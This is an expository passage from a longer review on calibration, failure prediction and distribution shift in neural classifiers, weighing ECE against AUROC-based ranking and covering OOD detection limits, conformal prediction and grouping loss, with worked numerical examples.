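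Five of the methods change how the network trains. Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. CS-KD penalises the network when its predictions differ between images of the same class, and an L1 penalty discourages large logits. The sixth method, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network unchanged.

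The methods improved calibration. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. The next table shows their effect on the AUROC (in per cent) for failure prediction on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.76 | 93.24 | 92.87 | 92.02 |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 91.18 | 91.17 | 90.25 |
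| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 85.30 | 84.45 | 86.01 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 91.86 | 92.31 | 91.32 |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 88.13 | 88.02 | 88.02 |
| L1 penalty | 87.19 | 91.08 | 91.40 | 88.35 |

Every method gave a lower average AUROC than standard training on every network. Focal loss lowered the ResNet110's AUROC by only 0.06 points, far less than the variation between runs, while label smoothing lowered it by almost 9 points. Label smoothing also raised the ResNet110's average risk (the error rate on the cases it keeps, averaged over all thresholds) from 1.0% to 2.5%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet fell by 0.2 to 2.3 points, and the ImageNet experiment showed a similar pattern.

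With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ResNet110's right answers, the system also accepted 45.0% of its wrong ones after standard training and 44.8% after label smoothing. Most of the AUROC lost to label smoothing must therefore come from higher thresholds, at which the system keeps only its most confident answers. A safety-critical system would probably use such a threshold.

Temperature scaling made little difference to failure prediction. Choosing the temperature on validation images made failure prediction slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues then used the test images to choose the best temperature for failure prediction, which no real user could do, and the improvement was negligible.

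They argue that the training methods do harm by lowering the network's confidence in all its answers, including the correct ones. In label smoothing with ten classes, for example, the target for the correct class might be 0.9 instead of 1. An easy image and a hard one then have the same target, and training penalises the network for being more than 90% confident in either. This removes some of the information about which images are hard. On the ResNet110, mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE but worsened it among correct answers, and label smoothing made the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more.

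ECE does not penalise this overlap. Zhu and colleagues point out that the best ECE requires the share of right answers in each group to match the group's confidence. For example, one-fifth of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be wrong. Failure prediction, however, works best when no group contains both right and wrong answers.

These results are strong evidence that a method that improves ECE won't necessarily help catch errors. They are weaker evidence that calibration itself does harm, because the five training methods change everything the network learns, not just its calibration. The networks are also typical of their time, and most of the methods curb overconfidence, a problem that several newer image classifiers don't have.

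Even in these experiments, a system could improve while its AUROC fell. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the WideResNet's AUROC from 87.75% to 87.47%, but it also lowered the average risk from 5.2% to 5.1% because the classifier became more accurate.

### How much better a ranking could be

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that hands over every case it would get wrong before any it would get right. If a classifier's overall accuracy is a and it keeps a share c of the cases, the ideal accuracy on those cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. The model in the ECE example has an overall accuracy of 78% and keeps 800 of the 1,000 cases. With a perfect ranking, those 800 would include all 780 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 97.5%. The model's actual accuracy on the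 cases it keeps is 82.5%, which is 15 points lower.

A better score could close only part of this gap. Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms, which cover inputs too ambiguous for anyone to predict which answers will be wrong, models too weak to learn the task well, ranking errors, the finite size of the test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Calibration methods that only rescale the confidence do little to reduce ranking errors. In their experiments on images and text, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and only calibrators that also used the network's internal features improved ranking meaningfully.

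Rabanser and Papernot also note that the literature conflicts on this point, since Galil and colleagues reported in 2023 that temperature scaling can help a model choose which cases to hand over. The disagreement may come partly from different uses of the word "calibration". Rabanser and Papernot accept that a model whose softmax probabilities are closer to the true ones also tends to rank its answers better. A better model can therefore improve both calibration and ranking, even though rescaling an existing model's confidence rarely improves its ranking.

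Researchers have struggled to find scores that rank better than plain confidence. Jaeger and colleagues compared many scores on six image collections, including wildlife camera photographs and microscope images of tissue. Softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over 50 random variants of the network, was best or close to best on familiar data and on every kind of shift except new classes.

ConfidNet, a competing method, is a second network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, it had a higher AUROC than the averaged confidence, but its average risk was also higher, at 7.3% against 6.7%. Averaging had raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, so there were fewer errors to detect.

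In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a single confidence value leaves out. They studied systems that recognise human actions from several kinds of input, such as video and estimates of motion between frames, and compared the combined system's confidence with the confidence from each input alone. The combined confidence was lower than one of the separate ones more often for wrong answers than for right ones, by 22.0% to 52.4% depending on the dataset. They discouraged such drops during training and added artificial examples in which the inputs conflict. This raised AUROC by up to 1.63% over the best earlier methods. At a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, it also reduced the share of errors accepted by up to 15.45%.

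Raw confidence is especially bad at finding high-confidence errors, because it ranks them among the safest answers. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) found that such errors can concentrate in small regions of the prediction space, and that sorting by raw confidence finds few of them. Scores that also measured how stable a prediction was, or combined several warning signs, did much better in the most favourable settings. This counts against relying on aggregate calibration, which can look good while one region is full of confident errors, and also against ranking by confidence alone.

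### The reply: thresholds, risk figures and doing both

Supporters of calibration reply that a ranking provides neither a threshold nor an estimate of risk. Fog could make every answer from a car's camera network twice as likely to be wrong without changing the order of the answers.

Jaeger and colleagues answer that users can set the threshold on labelled validation data without interpreting the confidence values. For example, they can choose a threshold that hands over 20% of cases, or one that keeps the error rate among the remaining cases to at most 5%. A hospital could also choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on its validation scans. If the cost of a handover changed at night, the hospital could recalculate the threshold using the same labels. Temperature scaling also needs labelled data, so neither approach has an advantage in that respect.

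This answer works well when one threshold serves many cases, but less well when the harm from an error varies between cases, for instance when a missed tumour would harm one patient more than another. The hospital would then need to know how likely each prediction is to be right, and working that out from the validation scans amounts to calibrating the score.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a network can have both properties. Training searches for weights that give a low loss, and a minimum is "flat" if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They reasoned that answers that stay correct after such changes should have a larger margin of confidence over wrong ones. To find flat minima, they combined two existing techniques. One averages the network's weights from several points in training, and the other trains the network to keep its loss low under the most harmful small change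 to its weights.

On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the ResNet110's AUROC from 90.76% to 93.76% and cut its ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. Both measures improved for all four networks on both CIFAR datasets. The combination also reduced a problem with standard training, in which AUROC fell in the final phases even as accuracy kept rising.

CRL, an earlier method, trains a network to rank examples by how often it classified them correctly during training. It raised the ResNet110's AUROC to 92.86% and cut its ECE to 1.65%. In these experiments, methods aimed at ranking also improved calibration, while training methods known for improving calibration made ranking worse.

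Each side concedes part of the other's case. Zhu and colleagues say that improving ECE need not worsen failure prediction. Jaeger and colleagues accept that calibration is useful when a person has to interpret a confidence score, when a rule refers to its value, or when someone wants to know whether a classifier suits an entire dataset. Supporters of calibration, such as Tambon and colleagues, treat distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as a separate requirement.

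Both approaches also depend on labelled data that resemble the data in use. Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm that picks the threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. They applied it to ConfidNet's scores on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 15%. The error rate reliably stayed below the limit on new images from the same distribution, but the guarantee began to fail when they corrupted the images.

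## The case that calibration on known data cannot cover unknown data

Sceptics doubt that tests on familiar data can show how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. Calibration is relative to a data distribution, so a result for one distribution applies to another only under an assumption that links the two.

Suppose a car's camera network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 of its answers on a test drive. Of these, 800 come from daytime images, where 95% are right, and 200 from night-time images, where 70% are right. In total, 900 are right, so the network is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. If the car then drives only at night, 30% of its answers at that level will be wrong instead of 10%. The night-time images look the same as before and have the same correct labels, but they now account for all of these answers instead of a fifth.

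A network whose confidence was right for day and night separately would have stayed calibrated. The same is true of any network whose confidence on each input matches the true probability that its prediction is right, as long as only the frequencies of the inputs change. But a calibration check can't confirm that the confidence is right for each input, because it compares averages over groups of inputs. Even a network that met this standard would lose its calibration if the probabilities of the labels for a given input changed.

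### Two explanations for the same unlabelled data

Garg and colleagues proved that knowing the full source distribution and how often each input occurs in the target data is not enough to determine a model's accuracy on the target data without labels.

In an invented example, half the patients at a clinic have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of the patients with flu and 30% of the others, or 60% of all patients. A model predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever, and it is right for 80% of patients. Its confidence is 0.75 when it predicts flu and 0.875 when it doesn't, exactly matching its accuracy in each case. Then the share of patients with a fever rises to 84%, and nobody has tested the new patients for flu.

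A nurse may have started to send home some of the patients without a fever. Flu is then as likely as before both in patients with a fever and in those without one. Only the inputs have shifted, which is called covariate shift. Or there may be an outbreak, so more patients have flu, but flu causes fever as often as before. This is called label shift. In that case, if π is the new share of patients with flu, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, so π is 0.9.

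| | Before | Nurse's selection | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Patients with flu | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Share with flu among those with a fever | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Share without flu among those without a fever | 87.5% | 87.5% | 44% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| ECE | 0 points | 0 points | 25 points |

The unlabelled data are identical in the last two columns, so no method that uses only these data and the source data can distinguish an accuracy of 77% from one of 88%. Average confidence equals the accuracy in the first case and is 11 points too low in the second. Without any assumption about the shift, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

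Ranking answers by confidence also fails in this case. Before the outbreak, the model is more confident, and more often right, about patients without a fever. During the outbreak, its answers about these patients become less reliable than its answers about patients with a fever, and the AUROC for failure prediction falls from 0.59 to 0.16. A doctor who reviewed only the least confident answers would spend nearly all their time on correct ones.

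Someone who knows the type of shift can calculate the new error rate by reweighting the source data. Under covariate shift, each source example's weight is its input's new frequency divided by its old frequency, which is 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 for patients with a fever and 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 for the others. False alarms made up 15% of the source cases and missed flu 5%, so the new error rate is 1.4 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 23%. Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. They are 1.8 for patients with flu and 0.2 for those without, so the new error rate is 1.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 12%.

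Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a method can identify the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible probability for each label given each input. Anyone who knows these probabilities can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of probabilities fit everything that is known. Take a classifier that, wherever the two sets disagree, picks a label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Its error rate is higher if the first set is the true one, and no one can tell from the available data which set is true. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target data.

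Garg and colleagues therefore conclude, in their Corollary 1, that no single method works for every kind of shift. No single method would cover both pure covariate shift and pure label shift, even if the shift were known to be one of the two. They accept that this also applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence.

They slightly overstate one result, claiming that in an example with two bell-shaped classes, the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. Their proof contains a sign error. A classifier that always picks the class that has become more common does better under label shift, and one that always picks the other class does worse, so some classifier in between has the same error rate under both assumptions. The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

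Unlabelled data can sometimes rule an assumption out. If 95% of the clinic's patients had a fever, a flu outbreak alone could not explain it, because only 90% would have a fever even if every patient had flu. But data consistent with an assumption don't confirm it.

### Confidence far from the training data

The clinic had already seen patients with and without a fever. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, many networks become more confident rather than less. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

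Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number α, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the two fastest-rising logits have the same rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

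For example, suppose a two-class network's larger logit exceeds the other by 5 when α is 10, which gives a confidence of 0.993. If the gap grows in proportion to α, it is 10 when α is 20, and the confidence is 0.99995. Temperature scaling with T = 2 brings the confidence back to 0.993, but doubling α again returns it to 0.99995. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a rule that rejects low-confidence answers can detect these inputs.

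The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two logits depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but not the attention layers of transformers, because they are not piecewise linear.

The theorem shows that fitting a temperature on familiar data cannot make a ReLU network cautious about every unfamiliar input. Its most restrictive condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can in principle produce confident predictions for them too. It also doesn't imply that a network will be overconfident in fog or at a new hospital, where the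 inputs may still be quite close to the training data.

Other types of classifier do become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance between an input and the training examples. When that distance is large, these networks give nearly the same probability to every class. The distance-aware models in the second section imitate this behaviour.

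### What a separate detector can learn

If a classifier's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, an engineer could train a separate detector for them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when this can work in principle. They studied an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples, then must classify new inputs of the familiar kinds and flag unfamiliar ones. They call this task learnable for a given collection of situations if, in every one of them, the algorithm's average loss approaches the lowest its type of model could achieve as the number of training examples grows.

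No useful algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone in all possible situations. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the extreme case, the two look exactly alike, so a detector can only accept everything or reject everything. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, it should accept everything and be wrong 10% of the time, but if 90% are unfamiliar, it should reject everything. The training examples contain no information about which case applies, because all of them are familiar.

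In ordinary classification, a limit on a model's flexibility (a finite "VC dimension") normally guarantees that it can learn from enough examples. Fang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this guarantee fails for OOD detection, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. When they don't overlap, fully connected networks of some size can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The same is true of detectors that apply a threshold to softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling.

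Strictly speaking, digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with more than 7,000 digits. The simplest detector that would satisfy the theorem accepts only images it has already seen, and in the worst case it would need about 256³⁰⁷² examples.

Fang and colleagues also found more favourable cases. If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, the task is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. With a suitable type of model, it is also learnable when all unfamiliar inputs lie at least some minimum distance from the familiar ones. Their examples include telling handwritten digits from photographs of objects. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar content or style, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,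 the task may not be learnable, but they leave this question open. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

These results concern the average loss of a detector whose decisions are already fixed. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which measures ranking. Aiming for good ranking instead of calibration therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

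Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached less pessimistic conclusions by relaxing the definition. Fang and colleagues required one guarantee on the speed of learning to hold for every situation in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also let an algorithm keep collecting examples until it had enough for the situation at hand. Even then, the task is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. It becomes learnable if, in addition, a minimum distance τ separates them or one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

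Their algorithm accepts an input only if the training examples rule out its being unfamiliar. If unfamiliar inputs are always at least τ away from familiar ones, the algorithm accepts every input less than τ from a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more examples it rejects fewer familiar ones. But it depends on τ, which an engineer can't measure without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

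### Detectors, stated assumptions and labelled audits

One practical response is to train the classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues preferred this to using a separate generative model, which learns what data look like, and noted reports that such models can rate unfamiliar inputs as highly likely. Half of their training examples were noise images, for which the network had to give every class the same probability, even after small changes chosen to make it as confident as possible. This training greatly reduced the network's confidence on noise and also reduced it on images from unrelated tasks, with a similar error rate on the original task. The method still depends on the engineer's choice of noise to represent unfamiliar inputs.

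Another response is to state an assumption and prove what follows from it. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes that only the proportions of the classes change within each group of people. A classifier's true and false positive rates in each group therefore stay the same as in the source data, and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the new proportions. In the outbreak, the error rate is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × 0.3, which is the 12% found above. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) assumes covariate shift and some further conditions, and identifies the target error even if only a selected part of the source data is labelled, as when a bank learns whether customers repay loans only from those it lent to.

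Much of this work uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The usual method takes a trained classifier and some labelled examples it did not train on, say 99. Each example gets a score, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The guarantee requires the new example and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new example's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated. But the guarantee no longer holds if the new example comes from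 a different distribution, because its score may tend to be higher than the old ones.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out that exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice, and that most remedies require prior information about the distribution shift. They developed a way to estimate from unlabelled data how much coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label) is lost. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, proved lower bounds on coverage when the inputs of each class shift by a limited amount. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on three image collections, but its sets were larger and therefore less informative.

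Labelled target data make such assumptions less necessary. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split a small labelled sample from the target population in two. They train an "audit model" on the first part to predict whether the original classifier's answer to each input is right, then use the second part to set the conformal threshold. One version of the method replaces the classifier's confidence with the audit model's prediction. Another uses that prediction to divide the inputs into more and less reliable groups, and guarantees coverage within each group.

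Standard conformal prediction with labelled target data already achieves 90% coverage overall, so the audit model's benefit is better coverage on difficult inputs. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that has memorised 90% of a population and is useless on the rest. Its prediction sets could reach 90% coverage while omitting the correct label for everyone it had not memorised.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue images, with a tumour classifier from one hospital and a target population in which 10% of the images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled target images, all the methods reached 90% coverage overall. On images where the classifier was unreliable, standard conformal prediction fell well short of 90%, even after temperature scaling. The audited versions came closer without making the prediction sets much larger on average. They acknowledge that a good audit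 model is hard to train with very few labels. The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the labelled images, so another shift would require another audit.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied how many labels an audit needs if every class must have its own coverage guarantee. A method without target labels can always meet this requirement by returning every possible label, but such sets are useless. Han and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, even unlimited unlabelled inputs aren't enough to determine how small the sets could safely be. Two target distributions can have identical inputs but differ in which inputs belong to a certain class. A method without labels must return the same sets for both, so it either misses that class too often in one or includes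 it needlessly in the other.

Their formula gives a modest size for the smallest useful audit. For 90% coverage of each of ten classes, with 95% certainty that all ten guarantees hold, the audit needs at least 57 labelled examples per class. With 100 classes, it needs 79 per class. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Rare classes also increase the amount of labelling. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, an auditor who samples patients at random would have to label about 57,000 to find 57 with the disease.

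### How arbitrary are real shifts?

Supporters of confidence-based methods reply that the impossibility results allow for every conceivable shift, but real shifts have causes and limits. A new scanner may change an image's contrast, but it doesn't swap the labels of healthy and diseased tissue. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the general theorems leave out. Fang and colleagues likewise treat their negative results as a reason to look for conditions under which detection works.

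Confidence may still be useful on new data. Garg and colleagues prove only that no method works for every shift, and a method that fails on contrived shifts may still work well on all the shifts a hospital will ever encounter. The theorems also don't show how much calibration a model loses under an ordinary change of weather or equipment, which has to be measured.

But accepting this reply also means giving up the claim that a model is safe to use elsewhere because it is calibrated on known data. The assurance now depends on an assumption about the shift, and success on past shifts supports that assumption only to the extent that the next shift resembles them. Han and colleagues found that thresholds set for each class on source data helped under some real shifts and failed under others. When only the class proportions changed, coverage stayed close to its target, as expected from the theory.

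Knowing the cause can often narrow the possibilities. The clinic's staff probably know whether a nurse has been sending patients home. If they don't, they can run flu tests on some of the patients without a fever, because the expected results differ most for this group. Out of 20 such patients, about 17 or 18 would test negative if a nurse had been sending patients home, but only about 9 would in an outbreak.

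## Whether calibration holds when the data change

The car in the previous section lost its calibration at night because its model gave easy and hard images the same confidence. The same can happen to any model that does this. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to equal numbers of inputs from two groups, and is right on 95% of group A and 65% of group B, or 80% overall. If group B grows to 90% of these inputs, the accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 68%, while the confidence stays at 0.8.

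### Grouping loss

Statisticians use the term "grouping loss" for differences in true risk among cases with the same predicted risk. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a cancer risk of 0.6. It is calibrated if 60% of them have cancer, even if everyone in one subgroup has it and only 20% of people in another do.

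Grouping loss is one of three parts of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the reliability term from the third section. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probability that the answer is right among inputs with the same confidence. The irreducible loss is what would remain if the model's confidence on each input equalled that probability. The terms for the two groups above are as follows.

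| | Equal groups | 90% from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 68% |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.1375 | 0.2095 |
| Brier score | 0.1600 | 0.2320 |

The grouping loss on the original data limits how much damage a change in the mix can do. Among inputs at one calibrated confidence level, let w be an input's new frequency divided by its old one. If only the frequencies change, then

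|accuracy − confidence| ≤ (standard deviation of w) × √(grouping loss)

This holds because the gap equals the covariance between w and the true probability of a right answer. In the example, w is 0.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root of the grouping loss is 0.15, and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which is exactly the 12-point gap. If the grouping loss were zero, no change in the mix could create a gap.

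Nobody can observe the true probability for a single input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss. They grouped test images by confidence, then used a decision tree to divide each group into regions according to the network's internal representation of the images. They fitted the tree on half of the images and used the other half to measure how much accuracy differed between regions within each confidence group, after correcting for chance differences.

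Of 15 classifiers trained on ImageNet, most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of ImageNet's classes in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Recalibration removed the average gap between confidence and accuracy but not the grouping loss. A recalibrated ConvNeXt was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other, because a correction that depends only on confidence can't separate groups A and B.

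On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. That is weak reassurance, because a rare group adds very little to the average. If group B made up 1% of the inputs at one confidence level, the grouping loss there would be about 0.0009, which would be hard to detect. But if B then grew to 90% of those inputs, the accuracy would fall from 94.7% to 68%. New data may also include inputs with no counterpart in the old data, in which case the bound doesn't apply.

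### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how reliable confidence remains when the data change. They compared plain softmax confidence and temperature scaling with several methods that average over many versions of a network. Their ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout averages many runs of one network, with different units switched off at random in each. Stochastic variational inference learns a distribution for each weight, then averages over networks drawn from those distributions. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that randomise only the final layer.

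For images, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. They fitted the temperature on clean images. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the intensity rose. The table shows the ECE for four of the methods, at the median and upper quartile of the corrupted sets.

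| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration, but much less on the harder sets. On CIFAR-10, its expected calibration error (ECE) at the lower quartile was 0.022, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.031. At the upper quartile, the ensemble had a much lower ECE.

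An ensemble can become less confident when the data shift because its members may start to disagree. If one network gives "ape" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "bear" 0.95, their average is about 0.5 for each. A temperature fitted on clean images is fixed, so it can't adjust to the shift. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shifts, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. Five members gave most of the benefit.

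Results were more mixed on other kinds of data. To create a shift in an ad-click prediction task, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the category values with random ones. Neither temperature scaling (median ECE 0.113) nor the ensemble (0.100) did better than no correction (0.097). On DNA from a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 0.9 confidence.

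Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. They tested networks that are now old, but they showed that a temperature fitted on clean data can fail under fairly ordinary distortions.

### Do newer networks hold up better?

Minderer and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2021. On corrupted ImageNet images, calibration worsened more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, than in other network families. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on three other collections of shifted images, including ImageNet-R.

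Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, because Ovadia and colleagues applied different methods to the same type of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared types of network. A better network can improve calibration on both old and new data, even if a correction fitted to the old data doesn't carry over to the new data.

Minderer and colleagues thought that, for the best model families, the loss of accuracy under shift probably mattered more in practice than the loss of calibration. They also compared two networks that could hand over uncertain cases, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network incurred a lower penalty at every handover rate up to 70%. This is unsurprising because the difference in calibration was so small, and it is weak evidence about shifts that raise ECE by 0.2.

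Part of the measured rise in ECE under shift may be an artefact. Minderer and colleagues show that chance differences within groups inflate ECE, and that the effect is larger when accuracy is close to 50%. In a perfectly calibrated group of 100 predictions, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy would average about 2.4 points by chance at 90% accuracy, and about 4 points at 50%. Gaps of this size matter when researchers compare errors of a few points, but they can't explain the largest failures.

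Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which are underconfident on ImageNet, were better calibrated on ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. A shift in the data usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which made the older networks more overconfident but partly offset the newer networks' underconfidence.

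The newer networks' better calibration was therefore partly luck, and temperature scaling could remove that part of the advantage. Fitting a temperature on clean images corrected EVA's underconfidence on those images, but that underconfidence had helped offset overconfidence under shift. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction. After correction, the newer networks were still better calibrated than the older ones, even under severe shifts.

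The advantage also depended on the task. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from earlier training on vast numbers of similar images, and such large collections are rarely available for medical tasks.

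### Repairs and what they assume

Several methods try to keep confidence accurate without labels from the target data. One of the simplest extends temperature scaling with images that have nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, describe how it works:

1. Take the labelled source images that would normally be used to fit the temperature, say 5,000 chest X-rays.
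2. Add about a tenth as many unrelated images, such as 500 photographs of textures.
3. Label each texture with the same probability for every class, so with two classes it counts as half "healthy" and half "diseased".
4. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on all 5,500 images, and use it for every new X-ray.

For example, suppose the two logits differ by the same amount on every image, and the classifier is right on 95% of the X-rays. Ordinary temperature scaling would set its confidence to 0.95. The textures count as half right, so adding them lowers the confidence to (0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1, or about 0.91. If accuracy at a new hospital is 88%, the classifier is overconfident there by 3 points instead of 7, but it is now underconfident by 4 points at the old hospital.

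The textures therefore add a safety margin, but they don't measure anything about the new hospital. The margin depends on how many textures the engineer adds and how the classifier responds to them. The next table compares this repair with four others that Roschewitz and colleagues discuss.

| Repair | How it works | What it requires of the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | Fits a more cautious temperature | No target data, but the loss of accuracy must roughly match the margin |
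| Simulated shifts | Randomly alters the source images before fitting the temperature | The alterations must resemble the real shift |
| Several domains | Uses labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, to learn which temperature suits which source | The target must resemble the sources in the fit |
| Distance from the training data | Adjusts the temperature for each input by its distance from the nearest training examples | Only the new input, but accuracy must fall with distance |
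| Ensembles | Averages the probabilities of several networks | No target data, but the networks must disagree more where they are wrong |

Of the three temperature-based repairs that make no assumptions about the target domain as a whole, only the distance method can treat two inputs differently when their original confidence is the same.

It could therefore separate group A from group B in the opening example, provided that the harder group lies farther from the training data.

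Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models to test most of these repairs on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners, chest X-rays from another source and tissue samples with different staining. For single models, temperature scaling with textures improved calibration under shift most consistently. It did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifts, but on several tasks it made calibration worse on familiar data. Adjusting for distance helped substantially with the mammograms, made little difference on many tasks and sometimes did harm on the tissue images.

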